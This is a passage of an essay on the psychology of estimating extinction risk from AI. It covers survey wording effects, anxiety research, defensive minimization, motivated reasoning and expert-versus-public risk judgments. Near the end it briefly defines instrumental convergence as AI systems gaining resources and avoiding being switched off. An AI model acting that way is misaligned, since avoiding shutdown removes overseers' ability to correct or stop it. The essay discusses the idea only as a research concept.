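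Ordinary forecasters in the project put the chance at 40% within three months and 41% within six. Superforecasters put it at 15% and 24%. If the risk were constant, a 40% chance over three months would become 64% over six, and 15% would become 28%. The superforecasters' six-month estimate was close to what a constant risk implies, while the ordinary forecasters' estimate barely changed when the period doubled.

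Kahneman's explanation was that people replace a hard question with an easier one. They judge how shaky the government looks, which doesn't depend on the date, instead of how likely it is to fall by a certain date. Giving the same probability for a shorter and a longer period could make sense if the government faced a single decisive battle in the first three months, but it is hard to believe that most ordinary forecasters had this in mind and the superforecasters did not.

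People might make the same substitution with AI, judging how convincing the arguments about extinction are and reporting the result whatever the deadline. Presumably few of the forecasters dreaded Assad's fall the way people dread extinction, so their answers show that people can neglect the length of the period even when they don't dread the outcome.

### Three versions of an AI question

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In the autumn of 2023, they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They randomly gave participants one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table combines their figures with the shares in the 2025 journal version, published under the same title by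 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

| What might cause the outcome | People who answered | Median | Mean | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The 100-year deadline made some difference to the answers. The share of people who gave at least 10% was six percentage points lower when the question had a deadline, which is a larger difference than chance would usually produce. The median was 5% either way, but that may be because so many people typed exactly 5%. According to the *FAQ* by AI Impacts, the group that runs the survey, the 45th percentile for these questions was also 5%.

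How much the deadline should have lowered the respondents' answers depends on when they expected the danger. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. On that forecast, much of the risk would come within the century, so the deadline should exclude little of it. But when they asked other participants a similar-sounding question about the automation of every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, which might put a good part of the risk after the deadline. The answers about timing differ too much between the two questions to show whether the deadline changed the answers about extinction too little.

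The answers to the question about control are harder to defend. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could destroy or disempower humanity, so its probability should be no higher than that of the broader outcome. Its median was twice as high, and its mean was about three percentage points higher, which is unlikely to be chance. The 2022 survey had the same medians and a gap of about five points between the means. Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but coherent groups should not give the narrower outcome a higher probability.

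Fear could have caused this if the thought of losing control is more frightening than the phrase "AI advances". Naming a cause could also help people think of ways a disaster could happen, whether or not the thought upsets them. The wording may also have led some respondents to assume that humans would be unable to control AI and then estimate how likely this was to end in extinction. That is a narrower question, and its answer could reasonably be higher.

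Another comparison in the same survey points the other way. Nearly all participants also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at everything, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The last category includes more than extinction, so it should have received at least as much probability as the narrower extinction questions. Its mean was 9%, while the means for those questions were 14% to 19%.

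Severity does not explain the difference well, because both kinds of question mention extinction. A simpler explanation is that people who must divide 100% among five outcomes have less left for each one, while people asked only about extinction don't have to consider what else might happen. Differences in what the questions asked people to assume may also have contributed. Whatever the reason, changing the form of the question moved the average more than the 100-year deadline did.

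AI Impacts finds the similar medians reassuring. It used different versions of the question to check whether the wording affected the result, and it interprets the similar answers as a fairly stable view among researchers that the chance is at least 5%. This fairly answers critics who suspect that one badly worded question produced the figure. It is weaker evidence that respondents weighed each question carefully, because people who ignored the deadline would also have given similar answers. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its FAQ lists those results as still to come.

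### Rounding, ignorance and inattention

Even clearly matching answers to two questions could have several causes, including rounding. A researcher who puts the probability of extinction at 4% within 100 years and 6% eventually, and who rounds to the nearest five, will answer 5% to both questions. Rounding can't explain everything, though. AI Impacts points out that someone whose real guess was one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%.

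Another cause is that some people have barely thought about the risk. In the 2018 survey, 49 of the 395 participants volunteered that they rarely or never thought about human extinction. Someone with no view about the risk may answer "5%" or "fifty-fifty" for both the next decade and the next century. People can also miss a deadline at the end of a long sentence, particularly in a survey with many questions.

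AI researchers who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5%, the same as the whole group. Some of them could not remember thinking about the subject at all. These researchers' answers can hardly have come from long-standing worry.

The survey's questions about progress show that estimates of timing can be badly inconsistent even when nobody mentions extinction. Grace and colleagues asked some participants for the probability that machines would outperform people at every task by certain dates, and asked others for the dates at which that probability would reach certain levels. The two groups should have given the same forecast, but the first put the 50% point 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away. If researchers are this inconsistent about when machines will outperform them, we don't need emotion to explain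 similar inconsistency about when machines might kill them.

Coherent answers also wouldn't show that worry had no effect on a person's numbers. Suppose Ruth calmly expects a 2% chance of extinction per decade, at a constant rate, which comes to about 18% for the century. Worry then raises her figure for the decade to 10%, and she correctly calculates that this comes to about 65% for the century. Both new figures are far too high by her own calmer standards, but they are consistent with each other.

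## Do anxious people state higher probabilities of catastrophe?

If worry raises stated probabilities, people who worry easily should give higher ones. Psychologists have tested this since the 1980s by comparing people's anxiety with how likely they think misfortunes are. Anxious people tend to rate misfortunes as more likely, but most of the evidence concerns events in their own lives, such as failing an exam or looking foolish in front of others.

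### Three kinds of anxiousness

*Trait anxiety* is a person's lasting tendency to feel anxious, and *state anxiety* is how anxious they feel at a given moment. Researchers usually measure both with the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, which Charles Spielberger and colleagues published in 1970. It has two sets of 20 statements about feeling tense, calm and so on. People rate one set by how they feel now and the other by how they generally feel, and each set gives a score from 20 to 80.

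Trait anxiety scores are hard to separate from depression scores. *Trait Anxiety and Pessimistic Appraisal of Risk and Chance* (Stöber, 1997) mentions correlations between the two of up to 0.70. The trait anxiety form also includes statements such as "I feel blue", which seem closer to depression than to anxiety.

*Intolerance of uncertainty* is difficulty coping with unclear or unpredictable situations. In a common measure, people rate 12 statements, such as "I find it stressful not knowing what will happen in the future", from 1 to 5. Some statements concern a need to know what is coming ("prospective anxiety"), and others concern freezing when things are unclear ("inhibitory anxiety").

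Anxiety could affect people's estimates of extinction risk from AI because the evidence is open to interpretation. *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* describes an experiment with ambiguous signals, in which anxious and depressed people more often responded as if the worse of two outcomes was coming. They might likewise read an ambiguous report about AI as bad news.

### Exams, bicycles and embarrassment

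Butler and Mathews (1987), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Risk Perception*, studied 57 Oxford undergraduates, of whom 31 were about to sit a major university exam. The students rated the likelihood of 48 good and bad events on a nine-point scale, a month before the exam and again the day before. Each event came in two versions, one about the student and one about someone else, such as "Sam".

Students with high trait anxiety tended to rate bad events as more likely to happen to them and good events as less likely, whether or not they had an exam coming. Their ratings for the other person were close to everyone else's. Butler and Mathews gave no effect sizes, but their test statistic implies that this pattern accounted for about 21% of the variation that the rest of the analysis left unexplained. That figure combines good and bad events and both versions, and for bad events alone, the difference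 between the more and less anxious students was not statistically significant.

State anxiety in the exam group rose from 37 to 49 as the exam approached, while it stayed at about 35 in the other group. The exam group's ratings of bad events also rose compared with the other group's, then fell a week after the exam among the 20 students who answered a third time. The day before the exam, the exam group gave particularly high ratings to exam misfortunes happening to themselves. Anxiety may have raised these ratings, but by then the students also knew how badly their revision had gone.

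Stöber worried that participants in studies like this might guess the hypothesis, so he told 68 students in Berlin that he was preparing materials for a study of creativity, and had them fill in gaps in short stories. In one, somebody has damaged the narrator's locked bicycle, and participants chose how bad the damage was and how often this had happened before, from "once" to "quite often". Trait anxiety correlated with gloomier answers overall at 0.25, and at 0.38 among another 60 students. The second correlation was still 0.38 after Stöber accounted for depression. But neither figure is a correlation with probability alone, because both also reflect how much the events mattered.

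Some of the students had first listened to nine minutes of Stravinsky's *Rite of Spring*, and the others to a calmer piece by Fauré. The Stravinsky made students more anxious but had no effect on their answers. Stöber pointed out that earlier experiments had used words to change people's moods. In a 1993 experiment by Constans and Mathews, for example, participants who imagined bad events then rated other bad events as more likely. Such words may bring misfortunes to mind whether or not they upset anyone. However, the music's effect on anxiety was moderate and had worn off by the end of the task.

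*The relation between worrying and concerns* (2007) found a similar link with proneness to worry. Participants listed the five bad outcomes they thought about most often and said how likely each was. Those who scored higher on the Penn State Worry Questionnaire, a standard measure of how much someone worries, gave higher probabilities. Because participants chose their own outcomes, some of the worriers may have listed outcomes that really were more likely for them.

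Booth, Aydın and colleagues (2026) found the largest correlation, in *Psychometric properties of the Probability Bias Measure*. Among 228 students at a university in Istanbul, recent symptoms of anxiety correlated at 0.52 with how likely the students judged 12 bad events to be, and depression correlated at 0.64. But the researchers had picked those 12 events from a list of 86 partly because they correlated clearly with symptoms and mood, which would inflate both figures. Several of the events, such as feeling flustered in front of others, are also close to being symptoms.

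Booth and colleagues' main score is the judged likelihood of bad events minus that of good ones. Its correlation with anxiety was 0.44 in the original group. In a second group of 170 students, a fairer test because the sample was new, the correlation was 0.34, and it was 0.28 among those who returned about four weeks later.

Participants in that study chose phrases such as "Would probably happen to me". Booth and colleagues avoided numbers because earlier research had found that anxious and depressed people's pessimism weakens when they have to give numerical probabilities. If that holds for extinction too, temperament should affect a percentage like Hubinger's less than it affects a phrase like "meaningful risk".

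The meta-analysis of fear and risk-taking by Wake and colleagues also suggests a smaller effect. The average correlation was 0.33 in studies that compared people with anxiety disorders to other people, but only 0.16 in studies that measured anxiety in the general population. For results on judged likelihood, it was 0.17. None of these figures isolates the link between trait anxiety and judged likelihood, because the 0.16 includes choices between gambles and the 0.17 includes experiments that frightened people on purpose.

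### Pointing out where the feeling came from

Anxious people may also be less likely to discount a feeling that has nothing to do with the question. In *The persistent use of negative affect by anxious individuals to estimate risk*, Gasper and Clore (1998) led participants to attribute their current anxiety to something irrelevant to the risk they were judging. This lowered the risk estimates of people with low trait anxiety but not those of people with high trait anxiety. A second experiment suggested that people discount a mood only when it is unusual for them, which would give someone who is nearly always tense less reason to discount today's tension.

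In a third experiment, Gasper and Clore changed what participants thought they should base their judgments on. When participants assumed that facts mattered and feelings didn't, attributing their mood to an irrelevant source reduced its influence even for anxious people. If the same is true of estimates of AI risk, reminding Ruth that she slept badly might change her estimate only if she is normally calm. If she is anxious by nature, the interviewer would also have to get her to answer from the facts.

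### Risks to oneself and to everyone

Butler and Mathews found the trait effect only for events in the student's own life. In an earlier study, they had found that anxious and depressed patients also rated bad events as more likely than other people did, especially events that would happen to the patients themselves.

Eisenberg, Baron and Seligman found the same limit in *Individual differences in risk aversion and anxiety*. Students considered choices such as whether to ask a classmate out or evacuate before a hurricane, and estimated the percentage chance that things would go well or badly. More anxious students avoided more risks, apparently because they thought bad outcomes more likely. In the second study, 175 students answered both for themselves and for an invented person, and the link with anxiety disappeared in their answers for the invented person.

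Butler and Mathews' explanation is that anxious people easily recall many threats to themselves but fewer to strangers. It is unclear what this implies for extinction. Nobody remembers an extinction, but an anxious person may remember dozens of stories about AI. Extinction would also kill the respondent and everyone they love, so it isn't only a risk to strangers. For a 75-year-old asked about extinction by 2100, though, the risk is almost entirely to others. A pollster could check whether anxiety predicts estimates better among younger people, or for shorter periods.

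A passing mood may affect a wider range of estimates than temperament does. As their exam approached, Butler and Mathews' students rated bad events as more likely for other people as well as for themselves, though this result was weak. Johnson and Tversky's sad stories, which created a mood unrelated to the risks, also raised estimates of how often misfortunes happen to people in general.

Anxiety can even be specific to one kind of event. *An investigation of whether patients with post-traumatic stress disorder overestimate the probability* (White, McManus and Ehlers, 2008) compared 43 patients with the disorder to 29 people with other anxiety disorders and 35 with neither. The first group gave higher probabilities for traumatic events, particularly the kind they had lived through, but not for every kind of bad event. So a high score on a general anxiety questionnaire may be a poor guide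 to how someone judges a danger as unusual as AI.

People seem to worry more about AI's threat to society than about its threat to themselves. In *Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025), 300 people rated statements such as "because of AI, I worry that something bad is going to happen to society" from 1 to 7. The average was 2.82 for threats to society and 1.89 for threats to oneself. The ratings measure worry rather than likelihood, and the study did not measure trait anxiety, but the difference suggests that studies of exams and bicycles may be a poor guide to estimates about AI.

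### Fear of AI is not a probability

Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues (2026) address the question more directly in *From Locus of Control to Fear*. In July 2023 they surveyed 1,849 young adults, with an average age of 21, in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine. Participants completed the 12-statement measure of intolerance of uncertainty and rated how afraid they were of four things, including robots that make their own decisions. Fear of AI correlated at 0.24 with prospective anxiety and 0.20 with inhibitory anxiety.

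Kerbage and colleagues did not ask how likely any harm from AI was, and the missing correlation cannot be worked out from the ones they reported. Suppose that intolerance of uncertainty correlates with fear of AI at 0.2, and that fear correlates with judged probability at 0.4, roughly the figure Ferrer and colleagues found for health threats. If the trait were linked to probability only through fear, their correlation would be 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. But there may be other links, and the mathematics allows any value within

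0.08 ± √((1 − 0.2²)(1 − 0.4²)) ≈ 0.08 ± 0.90

which runs from about −0.82 to 0.98. People who hate uncertainty could therefore fear AI more and still give lower probabilities of disaster.

Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024), in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, reported that 96% of 300 adults in Saudi Arabia feared death in connection with recent AI. They used an existing questionnaire about death, fate, guilt and meaning, and put the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each statement. Many participants probably ignored those words. Almost half were unaware of recent developments such as ChatGPT. At least 86 people also agreed both that thinking about death often made them anxious and that they weren't anxious about it. The 96% reflects general unease, or a habit of agreeing, more than views about AI. This study did not include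 a probability of extinction either.

### What a correlation of 0.2 would explain

If a pollster found a correlation of 0.2 between trait anxiety and people's stated probabilities of extinction, anxiety would account for 4% of the variance in the estimates (0.2² = 0.04). The other 96% would be due to everything else, such as what people had read, how they understood the question and how they rounded. The table gives the squares of some of the correlations reported above. It leaves out those from Booth and colleagues' first group because the choice of events probably inflated them.

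| Study | What went with anxiety | Correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stöber, 68 students | Gloomier answers about personal events | 0.25 | 6% |
| Stöber, 60 students | Gloomier answers about personal events | 0.38 | 14% |
| Booth and colleagues, 170 students | Likelihood of bad personal events minus good ones | 0.34 | 12% |
| Wake and colleagues, average of many studies | Judged likelihood | 0.17 | 3% |
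| Kerbage and colleagues, prospective anxiety | Fear of AI | 0.24 | 6% |
| Kerbage and colleagues, inhibitory anxiety | Fear of AI | 0.20 | 4% |

Suppose a population's estimates centre on 1%, with about two-thirds of people between 0.1% and 10%, and anxiety has a correlation of 0.2 with the logarithms of those estimates. People one standard deviation more anxious than average would typically say about 1.6%. If everyone were equally anxious, the variance would fall by 4%, and the spread on the logarithmic scale would shrink only to √0.96, or 98%, of its original size. Two-thirds of people would then fall between about 0.105% and 9.5%. An effect this small could not explain why Huang says zero and Yampolskiy says 99.99%.

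But the 4% describes differences between people, and fear could still raise the whole population's estimates. If alarming headlines frightened everyone equally and doubled every estimate, the correlation with trait anxiety would stay the same.

### When the danger comes first

A correlation between anxiety and stated probability could also arise because people who learn of a real danger become anxious, which is the first of Ruth's paths. This is easy to accept for state anxiety. It could also affect measures of trait anxiety, even though a lasting temperament should predate any question about AI, because people report their temperament in the present. Someone who has spent three years expecting a catastrophe may well say that they generally feel tense.

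Anxious people might also give higher estimates because they know more. Kerbage and colleagues suggest that people high in prospective anxiety may try to reduce their uncertainty by constantly searching for information about AI, and find more to worry about. If so, anxiety would have raised their estimates by leading them to evidence, and a calm person who read the same material might agree with them.

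For other misfortunes, some evidence suggests that expectations come before symptoms. Booth and colleagues cite research in which pessimistic expectations predicted later symptoms of depression. They also cite treatment studies in which changes in patients' estimates of the likelihood of bad events partly accounted for improvements in their anxiety. Neither finding rules out an effect in the other direction.

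For AI, researchers would need to question the same people several times, recording their anxiety and stated probability in, say, January and April. If anxiety raises estimates, then among people who gave the same estimate in January, the more anxious ones should have raised theirs further by April. If higher estimates cause anxiety, then among people who were equally anxious in January, those who gave higher estimates should have become more anxious by April. Both could happen. If alarming news raises both anxiety and estimates, and neither affects the other, then neither should predict a change in the other once the researchers account for what people have read.

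Old anxiety scores would be especially useful because this year's headlines can't have affected them. A long-running health survey that measured trait anxiety in 2015 could ask its participants today for their probability of extinction by AI. If the more anxious participants gave higher probabilities, that would be hard to explain by saying that learning about the danger had made them anxious. The correlation still wouldn't show whether anxious people had overreacted to the evidence or read more of it.

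## Can a low stated probability be a way of coping with fear?

An anxious person who reads every alarming story about AI may raise their estimate of the danger, while someone equally frightened may stop reading, decide the experts are exaggerating, and lower theirs. The second reaction is *defensive minimization*, which means judging a threat less likely or less serious because the thought of it is hard to bear.

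For this to lower Ruth's number, she would first have to take the threat seriously enough to be afraid. She would then look for something to do about it and find nothing, since a school bookkeeper can't stop a company from training its next model. But she could still reduce her fear by deciding that a catastrophe is very unlikely. She might tell a pollster 10% early in this process and sincerely say 1% at the end.

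### When fear leads to action

In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, Witte (1992) tried to explain why frightening health messages change some people's behaviour and fail with others. Under Witte's *extended parallel process model*, people first judge how bad the harm would be and how likely they are to suffer it. They pay no further attention if the threat seems trivial, but if it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether they can avert it.

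How people respond to a threat depends on whether they think the recommended action works and whether they think they can carry it out. People who are confident on both counts control the danger, for instance by using sunscreen to prevent skin cancer. People who are not confident control their fear instead. They avoid the subject, deny the threat or feel that someone is manipulating them.

Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, says people switch from controlling danger to controlling fear at a "critical point", when the threat seems greater than their ability to deal with it. People with no confidence in that ability reach this point at once, and highly confident people never do. For those in between, a stronger warning helps until they reach the critical point and then backfires. If Ruth thought nothing could be done about AI, a more alarming article could therefore lower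 her estimate.

Under the model, people who were never afraid can also give low estimates. In 1988, US officials urged 80 million households to test for radon, a gas that can cause lung cancer. The tests were cheap, but few people responded. People assumed that their own homes had less radon than average and underestimated how harmful it was. In Witte's view, radon never seemed threatening enough to frighten them. A pollster therefore can't tell from an answer of 1% whether someone has ever felt threatened by AI.

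The model is hard to disprove because it can explain very different reactions. Witte suggests that people who live beside a nuclear reactor might deny any chance of an accident, protest angrily or ignore the reactor, and counts all three as ways of controlling fear. The evidence that frightening messages backfire, as the model predicts, is also weak. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples and found that frightening messages worked better when they told people what to do, but found no conditions under which the messages backfired. However, those studies measured attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and someone can get vaccinated while still telling themselves they are unlikely to fall ill.

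### Finding fault with bad news

Studies of how people read health research give better evidence that people resist threatening conclusions. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) describes a 1987 experiment in which men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the health risks as serious. Among men, caffeine consumption made no difference to how convincing they found it.

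One objection is that heavy coffee drinkers may already have believed that caffeine was safe. The men help to answer it, because those who drank a lot of coffee presumably believed this too, but the article did not threaten them. Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken found similar resistance among coffee drinkers in 1992. Their participants read the threatening passages more critically and did not seem to skim them. Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000) cite both studies as evidence that health messages are often least persuasive to the people they most concern.

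In a later experiment, some people read that caffeine worsened a serious disease, and others read that it slowed the disease. Heavy consumers tended to doubt the first claim and light consumers the second. Both groups still recognised the stronger parts of the research, though they rated them less highly than other readers did. Kunda concludes that people believe what they want only if they can find a reasonable justification. Such justifications are easy to find for AI extinction, because the evidence is ambiguous and well-informed people disagree.

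These studies measured how much people believed an article, so they don't show that fear lowered a stated probability. Kunda also suggests that a wish may change what people take a number to mean without changing the number. In a 1966 study, participants who had put different amounts of effort into preparing for a test gave different ratings, on a six-point scale, of how likely they were to have to take it. But the percentages they gave for people in their position did not differ. Similarly, Ruth could say 5% and reassure herself that 5% is close to nothing.

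### Are people too optimistic about their own risks?

In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), Neil Weinstein asked 258 students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. On average, they considered themselves more likely to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. If this optimism protects people from anxiety, it should be strongest for the most threatening events. But Weinstein later noted in *Unrealistic Optimism About Health Problems* that the study found no link between how serious an event was and how optimistic the students were about it.

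Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, argued that people can produce this pattern without being biased at all. Suppose that a disease will affect 5% of students. One-fifth of them have a family history of it and a 15% risk, while the rest have a 2.5% risk, and everyone knows their own risk. A researcher asks them to compare themselves with the average student on a scale from −3 to 3. Those at half the average risk answer −1, and those at three times the average risk answer 2. The group's mean is then

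0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4

so the students look optimistic although each of them is right. Had they answered in percentage points, the differences would have cancelled out, because four-fifths of them are 2.5 points below average and one-fifth are 10 points above it. The rating scale compresses the large differences and so gives too little weight to the few people at high risk.

Harris's group later ran five studies that controlled for such problems and found no optimism. In 2013, James Shepperd, William Klein and colleagues, including Weinstein, replied that the criticism applies mainly to studies that average people's comparisons of themselves with others, and much less to studies that check people's estimates of their own risk against an objective standard.

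Comparing one's own risk with other people's is of little use when the risk is human extinction. Ruth may think she is less likely than her colleagues to get cancer, but extinction would kill all of them.

### Living with a 99% chance

Researchers can check individual estimates against an objective standard in the case of Huntington's disease, an incurable and fatal brain disorder. A person with one affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene that causes it, and a blood test can show whether they did. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used data on 1,001 at-risk people in the United States and Canada who had not taken the test. Participants stated their chance of carrying the gene from 0 to 100. Clinicians examined them for signs of the disease but did not tell them the results.

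Among untested people whom clinicians considered at least 99% certain to have the disease, the average stated chance was 52%, and 11% said there was no chance. The average need not reflect denial, because everyone knew about the 50% risk when they joined the study and some may have repeated that figure. The disease can also make people less aware of their own symptoms. But it is harder to explain the 11% as failing to update, because their answer was well below the 50% risk they started with.

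They planned as if their risk were even lower than they said. People who were sure they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who were sure they did not. Those who were unsure retired at the same rate as those who were sure they did not carry it, even when their symptoms implied a chance of 90% or more. Some may have been waiting for certainty before giving up their jobs. Still, people can state a probability that is far below a doctor's estimate but far above the one they seem to act on.

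Fewer than 10% of the participants took the test during the ten-year study. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025), which combined 92 studies with a total of 564,497 participants, reports that avoiding unwelcome medical information is common. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *One in three people avoid information about their own health* gives the rates for five conditions.

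| Condition | Share who avoided information or were likely to |
|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 41% |
| Huntington's disease | 40% |
| HIV | 32% |
| Cancer | 29% |
| Diabetes | 24% |

People were most likely to avoid information about the least treatable conditions, as Witte's model predicts. Low confidence in their ability to handle health decisions was also among the strongest predictors of avoidance. But a diagnosis is less useful when no treatment exists, so even a calm person would have less reason to seek one.

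Avoiding information is not a reliable sign of an anxious temperament. In a survey reported in *Dealing With the COVID-19 Infodemic*, people who found information about the pandemic distressing avoided it more. Once the analysis accounted for that distress, people with lower general anxiety avoided it more.

### When the threat is an electric shock

Patients differ in many ways besides how threatened they feel. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, avoided this problem by controlling the threat themselves. In their first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam briefly saw a striped pattern and said whether it tilted left or right. One direction meant a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within eight seconds. Participants knew which direction carried this risk, and their answers could not prevent the shock.

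Participants identified the pattern correctly 72.3% of the time when it was harmless and 68.6% when it signalled a possible shock. Three online experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money and found gaps of about 17, 4 and 8 percentage points. In all four experiments, the gap was larger when the patterns were harder to identify. More anxious participants showed more of this wishful thinking. In a fifth experiment with 600 people, wishful thinking appeared when the researchers described the money as a possible loss, but not when they described it as a possible gain.

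Larger rewards for accuracy did not reduce wishful thinking in the first three experiments. They did in the fourth, where participants could take their time and count coloured dots, but only among those who worked harder and became more accurate. People have nothing comparable to count when they judge whether AI will cause extinction, so wanting to be right may not protect them from wishful thinking about it.

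The shock experiment is the clearest evidence that a threat can lower people's belief in a bad outcome, though the effect on probabilities was small. Participants also said how confident they were in each answer, and their average probability of having seen the shock pattern was 48.6%, when the correct figure was 50%. A shift of 1.4 points would not turn 10% into zero, but the effect might be larger for extinction, where the evidence is far more ambiguous than it is for the tilt of a pattern.

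The result seems to conflict with the orchard experiments, in which a worse outcome raised estimates. Control might explain the difference, since the farmer could still protect his daughter from the poisoned apples but nobody could prevent the shock. But the experiments differed in other ways too, including that the shock threatened the participants themselves rather than a girl in a story.

### Nuclear weapons and psychic numbing

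In 1962, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of the Hiroshima bombing. Many said that soon after the explosion they had stopped feeling anything, although they knew people were dying around them. He called this *psychic numbing*, and later argued that a milder form allowed whole populations to live with nuclear weapons.

Numbing is a loss of feeling, so it doesn't necessarily lower the probability a person states. A numbed person could say that nuclear war is quite likely and feel nothing about it, while a person who minimizes the threat would say it is unlikely.

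In 1987, the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed surveys from the 1980s and reported that most Americans did not expect to survive a nuclear war, but seldom worried about one and did nothing to prevent it. Lifton's theory of numbing would explain this, but people may also have thought war was unlikely or had more immediate problems. Lifton's interviews can't show which explanation is right, because the survivors he interviewed went numb during a catastrophe, while the American public was only imagining one.

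One possible test is to make a distant danger feel closer and see whether people's views change. In two experiments in *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants worked with an AI system to imagine how long-term risks might affect their own lives. The risks felt 0.80 and 0.90 standard deviations closer to them than to people who wrote about an unrelated topic, but the effect on their attitudes was less reliable. Making a risk feel closer may therefore change people's views less than the idea of numbing suggests.

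### Denial or disagreement about AI?

A person can give a near-zero probability of extinction by AI without being afraid. They may think that current methods won't produce systems that could overpower humanity, that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, or that species like ours rarely disappear within a century. Superforecasters tend to give low figures for AI, and nobody can tell from the figures alone whether these forecasters are suppressing fear. Even if fear attracted someone to these arguments, a critic would still have to show what was wrong with them.

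People on both sides explain their opponents' views psychologically. *Why They Disagree* (2025) quotes six speakers who claim that researchers and institutions deny or avoid discussing the risks because the risks unsettle them. Another speaker attributes talk of extinction to men's anxiety about losing status to smarter machines. Neither accusation is backed by a measurement of what the accused people feel.

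Some low estimates may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey that asked AI experts how familiar they were with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Experts more familiar with the idea tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23). Of the experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising highly capable AI), 15% agreed that we can always just turn the AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

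Learning these ideas may have made some experts more concerned. Others may have ignored the subject because they already thought the risk was overblown. But an expert who found the subject frightening and avoided it would also be unfamiliar with the terms, so the survey can't rule out denial.

Several observations would give better evidence of denial, although each has another possible explanation.

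| Observation | Why it might indicate denial | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| People give lower estimates when they believe they can do nothing | They can reduce their fear but not the danger | People who can act may shade their estimates upward as a precaution |
| Someone's heart races while they give a near-zero estimate | Their body reacts to a danger they call negligible | They fear an outcome they really do consider unlikely, like the nervous flyer |
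| People turn down free information about AI risk | They expect it to frighten them | They think it would be useless or boring |

The first observation would be striking because news of a promising safety law should normally lower Ruth's estimate. If people can do something effective about AI, a catastrophe should be less likely. But if she had been keeping her estimate low to control her fear, the same news might raise it, because she could now bear to take the danger seriously.

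An experiment could also change the fear directly. Kunda describes research on people who had argued publicly against their own opinions. People who do this usually change their opinions to justify what they did, but participants who had taken a tranquillizer did not, apparently because they felt no discomfort to relieve. If Ruth's 1% is a way of keeping fear down, calming her by some unrelated means should raise her estimate, whereas if worry had pushed her estimate up to 10%, calming her should lower it.

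## Are experts' estimates less shaped by feeling than the public's?

Ruth keeps a school's accounts, so she may rely on her feelings when a pollster asks her about AI, having little else to go on. People who study a danger for a living should rely on their feelings less. A well-known claim in risk research is that experts judge a hazard by how many deaths they expect from it, while the public judges it by how much they dread it.

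### Fifteen experts and thirty hazards

The claim that experts' estimates are less shaped by feeling than the public's comes from *Rating the Risks*, a 1979 study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 items, while 15 professional risk assessors ranked it 20th. The experts' average ratings followed the number of deaths each item causes in a year more closely (correlation 0.92) than the League members' ratings did (0.62).

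Some of that difference may come from how people define "risk". If an expert takes it to mean "deaths per year", their ratings will have a correlation near 1 with annual deaths, however they feel about nuclear power. Sjöberg, who called the claim an urban legend in 2002, also objected that it rested on only 15 experts. They included a lawyer, a geographer and an economist, and none of them can have known much about all 30 items. In Sjöberg's own data, specialists in nuclear waste rated its risks far lower than the public did, but similar attitudes and beliefs explained the variation in ratings within each group.

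In 2001, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies that compared how experts and laypeople judged risks. They found little good evidence that the experts were more accurate, or even that expertise caused the differences in judgment. The experts tended to differ from the laypeople in age, sex and education, and few of the studies had allowed for this.

Slovic's group later tested specialists on their own subject. Members of the British Toxicological Society quickly rated 30 chemical items, including benzene, aspirin and second-hand smoke, as good or bad. They then judged the risk from exposure to each at less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. All the risks should have looked negligible, but 95 of the 97 toxicologists tended to see more risk in the chemicals they had rated as bad. The median correlation between how good a chemical seemed and how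 risky it seemed was −0.50.

A toxicologist could defend some of this, because many scientists think certain cancer-causing chemicals have no completely safe dose. Benzene might therefore deserve both the worse feeling and the higher risk rating. Still, a specialist's training evidently doesn't separate feelings about a chemical from judgments of its risk.

Experts' judgments of risk also differ by employer. In an American survey from 1992, Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Slovic found that toxicologists in industry considered chemicals less dangerous than toxicologists in universities or government did. Working for a chemical company may make chemicals seem safer, or people who already think chemicals are safe may be more willing to take the job.

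AI experts show a similar pattern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports how strongly they agreed, on a scale of 1 to 5, that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The average was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. The survey included at most about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship in Cambridge, so their average is rough.

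### Four months of argument

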